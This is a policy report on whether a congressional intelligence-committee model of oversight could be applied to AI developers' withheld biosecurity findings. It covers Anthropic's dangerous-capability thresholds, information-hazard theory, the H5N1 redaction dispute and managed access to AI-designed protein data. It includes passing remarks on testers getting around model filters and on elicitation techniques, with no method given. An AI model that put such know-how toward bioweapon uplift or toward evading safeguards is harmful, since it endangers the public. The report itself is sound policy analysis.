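# Classified intelligence and hazardous AI biosecurity findings: where the oversight comparison fails and what survives

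## Why compare AI biosecurity findings with classified intelligence?

Companies that build the largest AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and publish results in documents called system cards. In biology, a full account of how a model helped one person could help the next, so a developer may publish a withheld finding, which is a conclusion announced without some or all of the evidence behind it. One idea for checking such findings comes from the US Congress, whose two intelligence committees read secret evidence and can tell the public whether it supports what officials claim.

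Anthropic's release of a new model in two forms in June 2026 shows the difficulty. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted, went to a small number of vetted partners. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic says it thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judges that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

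Uplift here means how much more able a person is to carry out a harmful task with the model than with the other resources available to them. In practice, the comparison is usually with the internet, as Anthropic explained in the post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

### The two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but acknowledges that this is hard to establish with full confidence.

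CB-2 concerns new weapons and sets a much higher bar. The model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require. A well-resourced team could then get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Footnotes in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, give a rough sense of scale. The team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. The weapon would be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

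So the two June statements don't contradict each other. A model can make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed without replacing anyone on it, and that is roughly how Anthropic describes Mythos 5. But the verdict depends heavily on the word "substitute", which is recent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic reworded it after February 2026. Under the older wording, a finding of significant uplift would have been much harder to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed".

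Anyone can read the definitions and argue about them, but it is harder to determine where the model falls under them. Anthropic itself calls the CB-2 verdict "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

The card is more than 300 pages long, and its chemical and biological chapter describes trial sizes, scores, expert opinions and the company's reasoning. The table lists the main evaluations in general terms, alongside the further material a sceptic would want.

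| Evaluation | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three; the teams reported moderate-to-high uplift at most steps; stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan | The plans, the gaps, the scoring rubric, and the class of agent on which all five teams converged |
| Novel chemical agents | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet; uplift clustered at "moderate" | The plans and the rubric |
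| Protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours; two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs | The strategies and the graders' marks |
| Virology questions with images | A score of 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221 | The questions and the model's answers |
| Designing and predicting biological sequences | Eight attempts, with average scores above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants | The sequences |

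The crop exercise was the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. Expert graders estimated that the pairs' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. If generalists with the model can beat specialists who also have it, specialist knowledge is no longer what matters, at least for that task. But six pairs is a small sample, and the task was defensive.

Anthropic weighs these strengths against the two weaknesses it considers most disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found genuinely new, and it showed poor strategic judgment, for instance by carrying out plans whose flaws it had already detected. These weaknesses keep Mythos 5 under the threshold, but they are also the hardest part of the assessment for outsiders to check. While the model's strengths are documented largely through scores and rankings, the evidence for its weaknesses is mostly reviewers'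 opinions of plans and conversations that nobody outside can read.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* is an outside assessment of the CB-2 verdict on a later model, Mythos 5.1, based only on public evidence. It found that most of the verdict depended on human exercises of this kind, which may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. That criticism is fair, but outsiders can't take the assessment much further because they can't examine what the experts saw.

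Full access would not settle everything either. Anthropic says it could not empirically validate the biological designs the model produced, so neither Anthropic nor an outside reader of the complete file would know whether they work.

Anthropic doesn't say anywhere in the chapter that it left this material out because it was dangerous, and some omissions may simply be for brevity. It does say that the sequences are unpublished, which makes it confident that they were not in the model's training data. The scaling policy allows redactions for public safety, but also for legal compliance, privacy and intellectual property, and these rules cover the company's periodic Risk Reports, not its system cards. In a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the redacted text would either raise the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. The risk of misuse deserves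 deference and commercial sensitivity deserves much less, but readers can't tell which reason applies to each redaction.

The same problem arises when the government holds the evidence. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a dispute over whether one Anthropic product was too dangerous to sell. The government cited national security, and Anthropic replied that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. The writer complains that "we have no neutral way to settle it".

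Federal testers may well have seen more than the public has. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the testing framework was confidential. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. Testers may have found a model worrying or reassuring, and the public would not know.

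### How the intelligence committees came about

Congress has dealt with a version of this problem since the late 1940s, and for the first three decades it did so badly. The Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026) describes how two temporary Senate subcommittees oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in those years. They met rarely and behind closed doors, typically with only the chair and the CIA director present, and nobody kept records. Leverett Saltonstall, one of the senators in charge, said he knew as much about the agency's activities as was wise.

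Mike Mansfield, a new senator from Montana, proposed a joint congressional committee to oversee the CIA in 1953. He accepted that the agency needed secrecy, but feared that secrecy nobody could question would invite abuse. Two years later, a government commission recommended a permanent watchdog group that would include private citizens, partly to "enhance public confidence" in intelligence work. The Senate rejected Mansfield's plan in 1956 by 59 to 27. Richard Russell, who chaired one of the two subcommittees already overseeing the CIA, thought his colleagues could not keep secrets.

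The scandal that changed the votes broke in December 1974, when the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home, in violation of its charter. A month later the Senate set up a special investigation under Senator Frank Church. His committee worked largely from classified information, which the government formally marks as secret, with legal limits on who may see it. President Ford wanted the committee to release only a summary, but it published the whole report, six volumes and 2,702 pages, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021).

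Three weeks later, on May 19, 1976, the Senate voted 72 to 22 to create a permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The House created its own committee in 1977.

The Senate committee had 15 members, eight of them from four existing committees with a stake in intelligence. It controlled legislation and budgets for the CIA, and it had a process for releasing sensitive information. Members could serve for no more than eight years. Abraham Ribicoff, who steered the first version of the bill, worried that senators who stayed longer would "find themselves apologists for the intelligence apparatus". The committees receive classified briefings, reports and budgets, and the law requires the agencies to keep them informed.

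### How a statement can stand in for evidence

Suppose an intelligence agency claims, based on intercepted messages and an informant, that a foreign state is building a weapon. The public can't examine this evidence, but members of an oversight committee can. They can then say publicly whether it supports the claim, without revealing the evidence itself. Such a statement is an attestation.

A citizen who accepts an attestation is trusting not only the agency but also the people who checked its claim. They were in a position to catch a false claim, some of them would have been glad to, and they looked and did not find one. The attestation is worth something only because they could have reported otherwise. The old subcommittees produced so little trust because their chairs, despite having access to the CIA director, were content not to know very much and so could not vouch for anything.

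An attestation about Mythos 5 could be quite specific without helping anyone build a weapon. A reader of the full file might confirm that the five plans failed where Anthropic says they did, or report that the gaps looked easy to close.

Parts of this already exist. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave House committee staff classified briefings on their models' cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The briefings provided access on a related subject, but no public verdict followed.

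Anthropic's scaling policy comes closer. It provides for outside reviewers who receive a private version of a Risk Report, with few or no redactions, and publish comments that include whether the public redactions were reasonable. The company calls this an experiment and admits that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Review is compulsory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so a biological finding does not trigger it, however much the company has redacted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance, may request a review at any time. It did not request one for the August 2026 report, and the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should do so next time.

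For that report, Anthropic took the unusual step of giving a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and publishing the model's review of the draft, according to The Next Web. One criticism in the review was that Anthropic had redacted an incident in full when it could have published an abstracted account. This is useful for the public to know, and only a reviewer with access could have provided it, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own product.

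### The objections and the test

A brief search found no published proposal that explicitly models AI oversight on the intelligence committees, so the analysis here is this report's own. The comparison faces three serious objections:

- Secrecy in intelligence mostly protects sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques that collect the information, whereas a biological finding may be an information hazard, harmful because of what it tells whoever reads it.
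- Congress created the intelligence agencies and controls their money, but an AI developer is a private company, and it is not obvious who can compel it to show anything.
- A company that sells the model it is assessing has different reasons to exaggerate or play down a danger from those of a government agency.

Even if all three objections have force, parts of the arrangement might survive them. Four features seem to do most of the work in the committees:

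- Statutory access is a legal right to receive information that does not depend on the holder's consent.
- Clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information, though that person must also need to know the particular secret.
- Bipartisanship puts political rivals in front of the same evidence, so that their agreement carries some weight.
- Publication authority is the power to release information or conclusions over the objection of the body that holds the secret.

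Each of these features transfers to AI biosecurity findings only if the mechanism that made it produce trust still works there, so copying it on paper is not enough.

The eight-year limit on Senate membership is not one of the four, but it shows how the test works. Ribicoff reasoned that long service gives a senator a stake in the agencies. A biologist reviewing Anthropic's files could have a stake from the first day, through shares or a consulting contract, so a limit on years served could be adopted there but would not have its intended effect. Removing that stake would require a ban on financial ties, which Anthropic's policy already imposes on its outside reviewers.

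## Does the danger lie in the source or in the content?

An intelligence agency can often publish what it knows while hiding how it found out. Suppose an informant in a foreign ministry tells the CIA that his government is building a weapon. The president can announce this without mentioning the informant, whose identity is the secret that needs protecting. The foreign government will still learn that it may have a leak and look for it, but the announcement won't make anyone better at building the weapon.

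With a hazardous biological finding, by contrast, the danger lies in the content. A model might work out how to get past an obstacle that stops most people who try to make a biological weapon. That solution would be just as dangerous if a university or a hobbyist had found it, so removing the developer's name from the document would make nobody safer.

If that is right, attestation has a serious problem, because it depends on telling the public a conclusion while withholding the evidence, and in biology the conclusion may itself have to stay secret. Mistakes are also harder to repair, since an agency can sometimes get an exposed source out of the country and can replace a broken code, but nobody can make a leaked idea secret again. The overseers also become a risk, because a reviewer who reads a biological file could learn something useful to anyone who wants to cause harm, while a senator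 who reads an intelligence file may learn a name that matters to one foreign government.

### What the law keeps secret

US law fits this picture of intelligence quite well. Under the National Security Act, as published on the federal site govinfo, the Director of National Intelligence "shall protect" intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure. The same subsection requires the director to have agencies prepare their reports "in such a way that source information is removed", so that more people can read them.

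Until 2022 the director only had to issue guidelines on this. Congress then changed "guidelines" to "requirements", according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal law. The changes also required agencies to protect sources and methods in the reports they must send to Congress, except in reports that go only to the intelligence committees. Congress evidently assumes that a report can usually remain useful without its sources, and it allows the committees to see a fuller version.

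But sources are only part of what the government keeps secret. Section 1.4 of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classification, lists eight subjects that officials may classify if they can describe the damage disclosure could do to national security. Three of these largely protect where information came from. They are foreign government information; intelligence activities, sources and methods, together with cryptology; and foreign relations, including confidential sources. The other five protect content:

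- military plans, weapons systems and operations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities
- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructure, projects, plans and protection services
- the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction

The CIA's short guide to these categories, *Classification Categories Executive Order 13526*, identifies the three that protect provenance as the most relevant to the agency's work. That may be why the contrast with biology seems so sharp. People tend to associate "classified" with spies, whose secrets are mostly about sources.

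The rules on how long information stays classified, however, give some dangerous content the same long protection as an informant's name. When officials classify something, they normally set an expiry date no more than 25 years ahead. Agencies can hold some historical records back for up to 50 years. Beyond that, the order makes a standing exception for only two kinds of information: the identity of a human source and the "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction". Nuclear weapons information also has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which is secret because of its subject.

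Governments therefore have decades of practice at keeping dangerous content secret while admitting that the weapons exist. This problem is not unique to biology, contrary to the objection, although the objection may be right that biology makes it worse.

### Kinds of hazardous information

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of the forms matter most for biology:

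- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A capable team may need little more than the knowledge that a fission bomb is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones saves an adversary much of the search.

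Bostrom's other three forms are less obvious. A template hazard arises when people have an example to imitate, and an evocation hazard arises when a vivid presentation provokes a reaction that dry prose would not. A signalling hazard arises when a communication reveals something about its sender. A black bar across a page can do this by showing that the publisher thought the words underneath were worth hiding.

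An informant's name is also an information hazard by this definition, because it is true information that enables someone to do harm. Bostrom treats national security as the standard setting for "enemy hazard", where information makes an opponent stronger. He also includes the harm to a company when a rival obtains its intellectual property. Both of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions in the Mythos Preview report, misuse and commercial sensitivity, would therefore count as information hazards, although a commercial leak mainly hurts Anthropic.

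So the label "information hazard" applies to both biology and espionage, because files in both fields contain true statements that could get people killed. The useful question is which statements are that dangerous.

### Who could use the information

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the danger of a piece of biological information depends on who might use it. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing something easy to discover adds little risk, since they probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing the same information can add significant risk, because most of them would never have discovered it on their own.

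A sentence about where a model helps could be new to someone with the basic training described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and obvious to the expert team described in CB-2. Anyone deciding whether to publish it therefore has to decide first whom they are worried about.

Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece is the most hazardous because finding it removes the most difficulty. That piece may be a practical skill that scientists rarely write down rather than an experimental result. Information is especially valuable to an attacker when it can substitute for something scarce, such as money or equipment. The danger can also grow over time if a technique the attack depends on becomes cheap.

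The puzzle creates a conflict for an AI developer. If tests show that a model supplies the hardest piece, both the public and an attacker have more reason to know this than almost anything else about the model.

Lewis and colleagues don't conclude that silence is safe. In one of their cases, researchers reported in 2013 finding a new toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They got permission to publish without the genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but withholding it limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the researchers had apparently overstated the danger.

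That case is a good argument for having somebody check. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, but add that information clarifying the hazard is then very valuable. An independent reader who can tell that a finding is less dangerous than it looks provides that information.

### Turning the analysis into a decision

The research organisation RAND has tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for deciding what to publish from RAND's own biosecurity research. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its intended scope includes AI in biology.

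Researchers fill in a ten-question form with their proposal. If the project goes ahead, they answer 16 more detailed questions within eight weeks of starting, or by the midpoint of a short project. They repeat both forms before publication, in case the work has turned up something unexpected. Along the way they score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. The likelihood scale comes from the standard that US intelligence analysts use to express probability, with its seven bands merged into five. A five-by-five matrix then turns the two scores into a recommendation:

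| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish the results, but leave out hazardous material such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls in the intermediate group.

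The intermediate recommendation resembles an intelligence agency's practice of publishing a conclusion without the method behind it, but the reasons differ. An agency hides a method so that its target can't block it, while a biologist hides a method so that readers can't repeat it. Switching to a different method would therefore solve the agency's problem but not the biologist's.

Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same box, although one is a hundred times the other, so unlikely catastrophes need separate judgment. This is a serious limitation for AI biosecurity assessments, which are mainly about unlikely catastrophes. The framework also leaves the final decision with RAND's managers, who may consult outside experts but don't have to follow their advice. A developer that adopted the framework would have a more orderly way to decide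 what to withhold, but the public would have no new reason to believe the result.

### Two invented findings, layer by layer

Releasing a finding a little at a time is the easiest way to see the difference between the two kinds of secret. The first example is an invented AI finding, and each row is more specific than the last about the biology or the test.

| Layer | Invented release | What an attacker gains | What a critic gains |
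|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The model substantially helps people with basic training." | A reason to try this model | A claim, with no way to test it |
| Effect size | People with the model completed twice as many steps correctly as people with only the internet. | A rough idea of how much help to expect | A way to judge the word "substantially" |
| Study design | The developer assigned 60 people at random, and graders did not know who had used the model. | Very little | A way to judge whether the result is reliable |
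| Task areas | Nearly all the gain came at one named stage. | The stage where people usually fail and the model makes up for it | A way to judge whether the gain matters |
| Transcripts | The participants' questions and the model's answers | The help itself | A way to check whether the answers are right |

The second example is the invented foreign weapon from the start of this section.

| Layer | Invented release | What the foreign state gains | What a critic gains |
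|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The state is building the weapon." | Knowledge that the US has noticed | A claim, with no way to test it |
| Confidence | "We have high confidence in this." | A hint that the evidence comes from close to the programme | A sense of how far to rely on it |
| Type of source | "We have intercepted messages and an informant." | A reason to change its communications and question its staff | A way to judge whether the evidence is independent |
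| Identity of source | The informant's name and post | The informant | A way to judge whether he had reason to lie |

In the AI example, danger rises unevenly as the information becomes more specific. The effect size and the study design give an attacker almost nothing. The task areas are much more dangerous because they point to the hardest part of the problem. Transcripts are more dangerous still because an attacker who has them can do without the model. An attacker with only the less specific information still needs the model, which a developer can keep behind filters or restrict to vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

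In the intelligence example, the danger depends on the source. If the agency had spotted the weapon in a commercial satellite photograph, it could publish the photograph, but if it had heard about the weapon from one of four people in a room, publishing the same information might get someone killed. The AI transcripts, by contrast, would be just as dangerous if someone else had produced them.

The two patterns overlap. Detailed content can reveal its source. If only four people heard a minister's remark, quoting it narrows the possible sources to those four. Harmless facts can also become harmful in combination. The Obama administration's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. An AI developer could create the same problem by publishing scores for numbered tasks in one document and a list of the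 tasks in another.

A publisher also can't count on the lower layers staying hidden. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish distinguish between giving a bad actor an idea and giving implementation details to someone who already has the idea. In one of their imaginary cases, a researcher describes a vulnerability but carefully leaves out the methods. Another researcher, who also wants to prevent harm, then works out the procedures and publishes them. A developer that named the stage where its model helped most could set off the same sequence.

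### AI tests have sources and methods too

Part of an AI biosecurity file is secret for much the same reasons as an intelligence file. The closest match is the test itself. If a developer publishes its questions, the next model may train on them, and a high score will no longer mean much, just as a listening device is of little use once disclosed. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it pointed out that the sequences in its biological design test were unpublished.

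Another example is elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's full ability, such as careful instructions, extra software or further training. A detailed account of them could help an attacker get more out of the same model. But a reviewer could confirm that the testers had tried hard enough without describing what they did, just as a committee can vouch for an intercept without explaining how the agency made it.

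Results about safeguards usually stay dangerous for less time. If testers find a way around a filter, publishing it straight away would help attackers, but the danger should fall once the developer has fixed the problem. In a reading guide to information hazards, Nonlinear notes that computer security researchers already have a norm of waiting for a fix before publicising a vulnerability. Biological knowledge that a model has revealed has no equivalent fix, because it remains true even if the developer changes the model.

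Some testers may have rare skills, and publishing their names could lead others to pressure them or try to recruit them. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard, where having information makes someone a target. But names also help outsiders judge whether the testers were qualified and whether the developer was paying them. A reviewer could read the names in private and report on both points.

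The conclusion can be released without revealing any of these four secrets, so the comparison with intelligence works well for this part of the evidence. Calling a developer's whole file an information hazard hides the fact that only part of it is one.

### When the verdict alone is dangerous

The hardest cases are those in which even the top layer does harm. Some historical evidence suggests that an official expression of concern can do this. Lewis and colleagues write that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that such weapons were useful, which inspired its own programme. They also write that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one.

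Both claims are about motives, which are hard to establish, and Lewis and colleagues take them from other historians and journalists. Atanda and colleagues instead stress how much the al-Qaeda programme's leaders took from open scientific journals. The accounts are compatible, since public concern may have suggested the idea before the journals supplied methods. If so, the verdict had an effect, but it became a threat only in combination with the lower layers.

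Those examples also concern a whole class of weapons that the potential attackers had apparently not thought much about at the time. One more general warning about AI and biology is unlikely to have the same effect now. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 can help well-resourced threat actors, but it named no method or stage of the work, and people have been discussing the possibility for years. The statement could still steer someone towards one company's product, which is a good reason to have safeguards on that product.

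A bare verdict is more dangerous when it is both new and narrow. A capable team that reads "The model has found a new route to a particular kind of weapon" learns that a route exists and roughly where to look, even if the verdict contains no data. "The model can help with biological weapons" gives them much less direction because it covers a huge area. Working out that something is possible in principle may be harder than doing it, and one of the remarks collected by Nonlinear is that it is easy to imagine cases where "the general idea comprises most of the danger".

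This makes CB-2 more delicate to report on than CB-1. Reporting that a model has crossed CB-1 reveals no new kind of weapon, because that threshold covers only known ones. Reporting only that a model has crossed CB-2 is also safe enough, because the threshold is a broad category. But a critic could reasonably ask what the model did to cross it, and the answer could reveal a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's current verdict is "not crossed", so it has no crossing to explain.

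Keeping quiet doesn't always solve the problem. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. How often this happens is unclear. Nonlinear points out that the well-known examples are all failures, because nobody hears about the attempts that worked.

Intelligence agencies have a partial answer. When the existence of a record is secret, the executive order allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. This protects the secret only if the agency also gives the same response when it has no secret record to hide. A reviewer of AI findings would need to be similarly consistent. If the reviewer published a verdict on every model except one, readers could infer that the missing verdict concerned a hazardous finding. Publishing a statement for every model in the same fixed form, with the same few headings, would reveal much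 less.

### What an overseer could safely publish

The objection holds for task areas, transcripts, and the rare verdict that describes something new and narrow. Their content is itself dangerous, so protecting the sources would not make them publishable. The objection fails for most verdicts, and for effect sizes and study designs, which a reviewer could discuss at some length.

The remaining contrast is mostly in which part of the explanation has to be secret. An intelligence committee can often describe in detail what a foreign state is doing but must be vague about how anyone knows. A reviewer of a biological finding would have to be vague about what the model can do but could be quite open about how the testers found out, including how many people took part, what they were compared with, who graded the work and how much the graders disagreed.

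In one respect this helps outside checking, because the details that can be published are the ones that show whether a result is reliable. An agency can fairly say that a full account of its evidence would expose a source, but an AI developer can't give that reason for leaving out its study design unless the design itself reveals tasks or techniques. For example, MCNAIR could not determine from public evidence exactly how many experts were behind the Mythos 5.1 verdict. That number would help a critic, and it is hard to see how it would help anyone make a weapon.

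## What happened when hazardous biology was withheld without being classified?

Biologists have tried publishing a dangerous conclusion without the details needed to repeat the work. The best-known attempt concerned two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012. The US government never classified them, so everyone involved had to improvise procedures that an intelligence agency already has, such as a way to decide who may read the withheld details.

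### The request to redact the bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. H5N1 rarely passes between people but often kills those who catch it. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003.

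Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, and the papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises federal departments. In December the board recommended that the journals leave out key details.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why. Until then, nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. The answer mattered to anyone preparing for a pandemic, so the board wanted the journals to publish it, but the details would help someone else make such a virus. After hearing from flu and public health experts, the board decided that the possible harm outweighed the benefits of the research (*The NSABB Recommendations*, 2012).

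The board was therefore trying to release the general finding and withhold the details, but it could only advise. The government endorsed its recommendation and forwarded it to the researchers and journals, who apparently had no legal duty to comply. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, with classification and, in some cases, export controls as the main exceptions.

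Congressional intelligence committees oversee officials who have the legal power to keep secrets and may use it too freely. The H5N1 case posed almost the reverse problem, because the people who held the information wanted to publish it and the government had no routine way to stop them.

The board also had to rely on what the researchers sent. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that they supplied additional data only after the December recommendation. A committee with statutory access could have demanded that data at the start. It might still have asked for redactions, but it would have judged the full results.

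### Who could have the missing details?

Redaction works best when the people who need the missing details can still get them. Here, those people included flu researchers and health officials around the world, some in countries where the virus was circulating. Knowing which changes to look for might help them spot a dangerous strain early.

The government had no working system for sharing the details with them. In March 2012 the board was still urging the government to build one, saying the need "has never been more apparent". The board attributed the lack of a system to "complex questions", many of them legal, but did not list the questions.

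Somebody would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers had a legitimate need, verify their identities, and stop the details from spreading through their laboratories. Classification comes with rules for all of this, but it limits access to people with a clearance, and few foreign health officials would have had an American one. The board needed an equivalent of clearance that a virologist in Jakarta or Cairo could obtain within weeks.

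### The reversal

At a WHO technical meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified what they had done. They then revised their papers. The WHO advised publishing both in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) called the NSABB back for a closed session on March 29 and 30. Members read the revised papers and questioned the authors. They also heard from journal editors, flu specialists and security experts, and the programme included a classified briefing. Then they voted:

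- All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full.
- On Fouchier's paper, 12 members recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections, and six opposed publication.

The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term. They also expected the data to improve surveillance, and worried that other countries would accuse the US of hiding information useful to public health. That could damage the cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on.

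The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". The majority denied that his virus combined the properties that would make it most dangerous, but the dissenters thought the same data showed that it did. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in real time. They thought that focusing on the laboratory's results might even distract officials from the changes that mattered in nature.

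This vote was the part of the H5N1 episode closest to an attestation by an intelligence committee. The public learned that 18 people had seen evidence it could not see, how they split and what they disagreed about. If the board had announced only that it approved publication, the public would not have known that a third of its members considered one of the papers dangerous.

But outsiders still had to take part of the case for publishing on trust. The board mentioned new evidence that the data would help surveillance but did not elaborate, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Outsiders could learn something from the dissent, since members who had attended the same session thought the benefits would be slow to arrive.

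The vote was advisory. The NSABB (2012) said in a press statement that its advice would go to the NIH director and the HHS secretary, and that HHS would then consult the rest of the government. The secretary agreed on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board could not have released anything on its own if the secretary had disagreed. This limit did little harm because the authors already had the papers and were eager to publish. An advisory board reviewing the file of an AI developer that preferred not to publish would be in a much weaker position.

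The request for secrecy probably delayed the papers by some months, and it made them famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that arguing publicly over whether to release information draws attention to it and shows bad actors what experts fear. They recommend deciding whether to release results before the work starts. The NSABB agreed, and welcomed a new government policy for reviewing risky experiments early. But that policy covered only federally funded research, so it would not have applied to a company paying for tests of its own AI model.

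### The toxin that turned out to be less dangerous

In 2013, researchers reported a botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence. That decision caused less argument and arguably had worse results. An existing antitoxin turned out to work against the toxin. The original papers are in the 2014 volume of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, and the correction is in the 2016 volume.

The secrecy had a sensible end point, because the reason for withholding the sequence would disappear once someone found an antitoxin. But the scientists best placed to find one were among those who could not see the sequence, which made it harder to discover that the secrecy was unnecessary.

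This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. But in a commentary on the reassessment, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, the microbiologist Paul Keim wrote that it is unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Outsiders can't easily rule out such motives when the people making a claim also hold the evidence for it. An independent laboratory with access from the start could have tested the claim without making the sequence public.

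An AI developer could make the same mistake when it withholds a model's plans because its own reviewers consider them workable. An outside expert might notice a fatal flaw, but only after reading the plans.

### Managed access for AI-designed proteins

In a more recent case, an outside body was given the sensitive material. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, which reported that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins in ways that were missed by the software DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous material.

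The team began work in late 2023 and kept it confidential. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team spent ten months testing the weakness and developing fixes with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. It announced the problem only after the fixes were widely used.

Microsoft consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts about how much to publish, and some wanted full transparency while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague to reproduce the study, according to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2025). Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was not surprised, since the team was trying to prevent bad actors from reproducing parts of the study.

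The solution was to publish the paper and deposit the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard into several tiers, which Microsoft describes as ranging from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software.

Researchers who want access tell IBBIS their name, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

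This provides much of what the NSABB wanted in 2012. The committee's checks partly serve as a security clearance, and the questions about intended use resemble a need-to-know test. A foreign scientist can apply without involving the US government. The main difference is enforcement, because breaking the agreement is a breach of contract, while leaking classified information can lead to prison.

The scheme is weaker as a check on the organisation that supplied the secret. Microsoft chose to hand over the data, and a company with something embarrassing to hide could choose not to. IBBIS is also connected to the paper. On a podcast, Microsoft introduced Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, as a co-author. Her expertise helps in judging requests, but a committee meant to check the paper's claims would need some independence from the people who made them.

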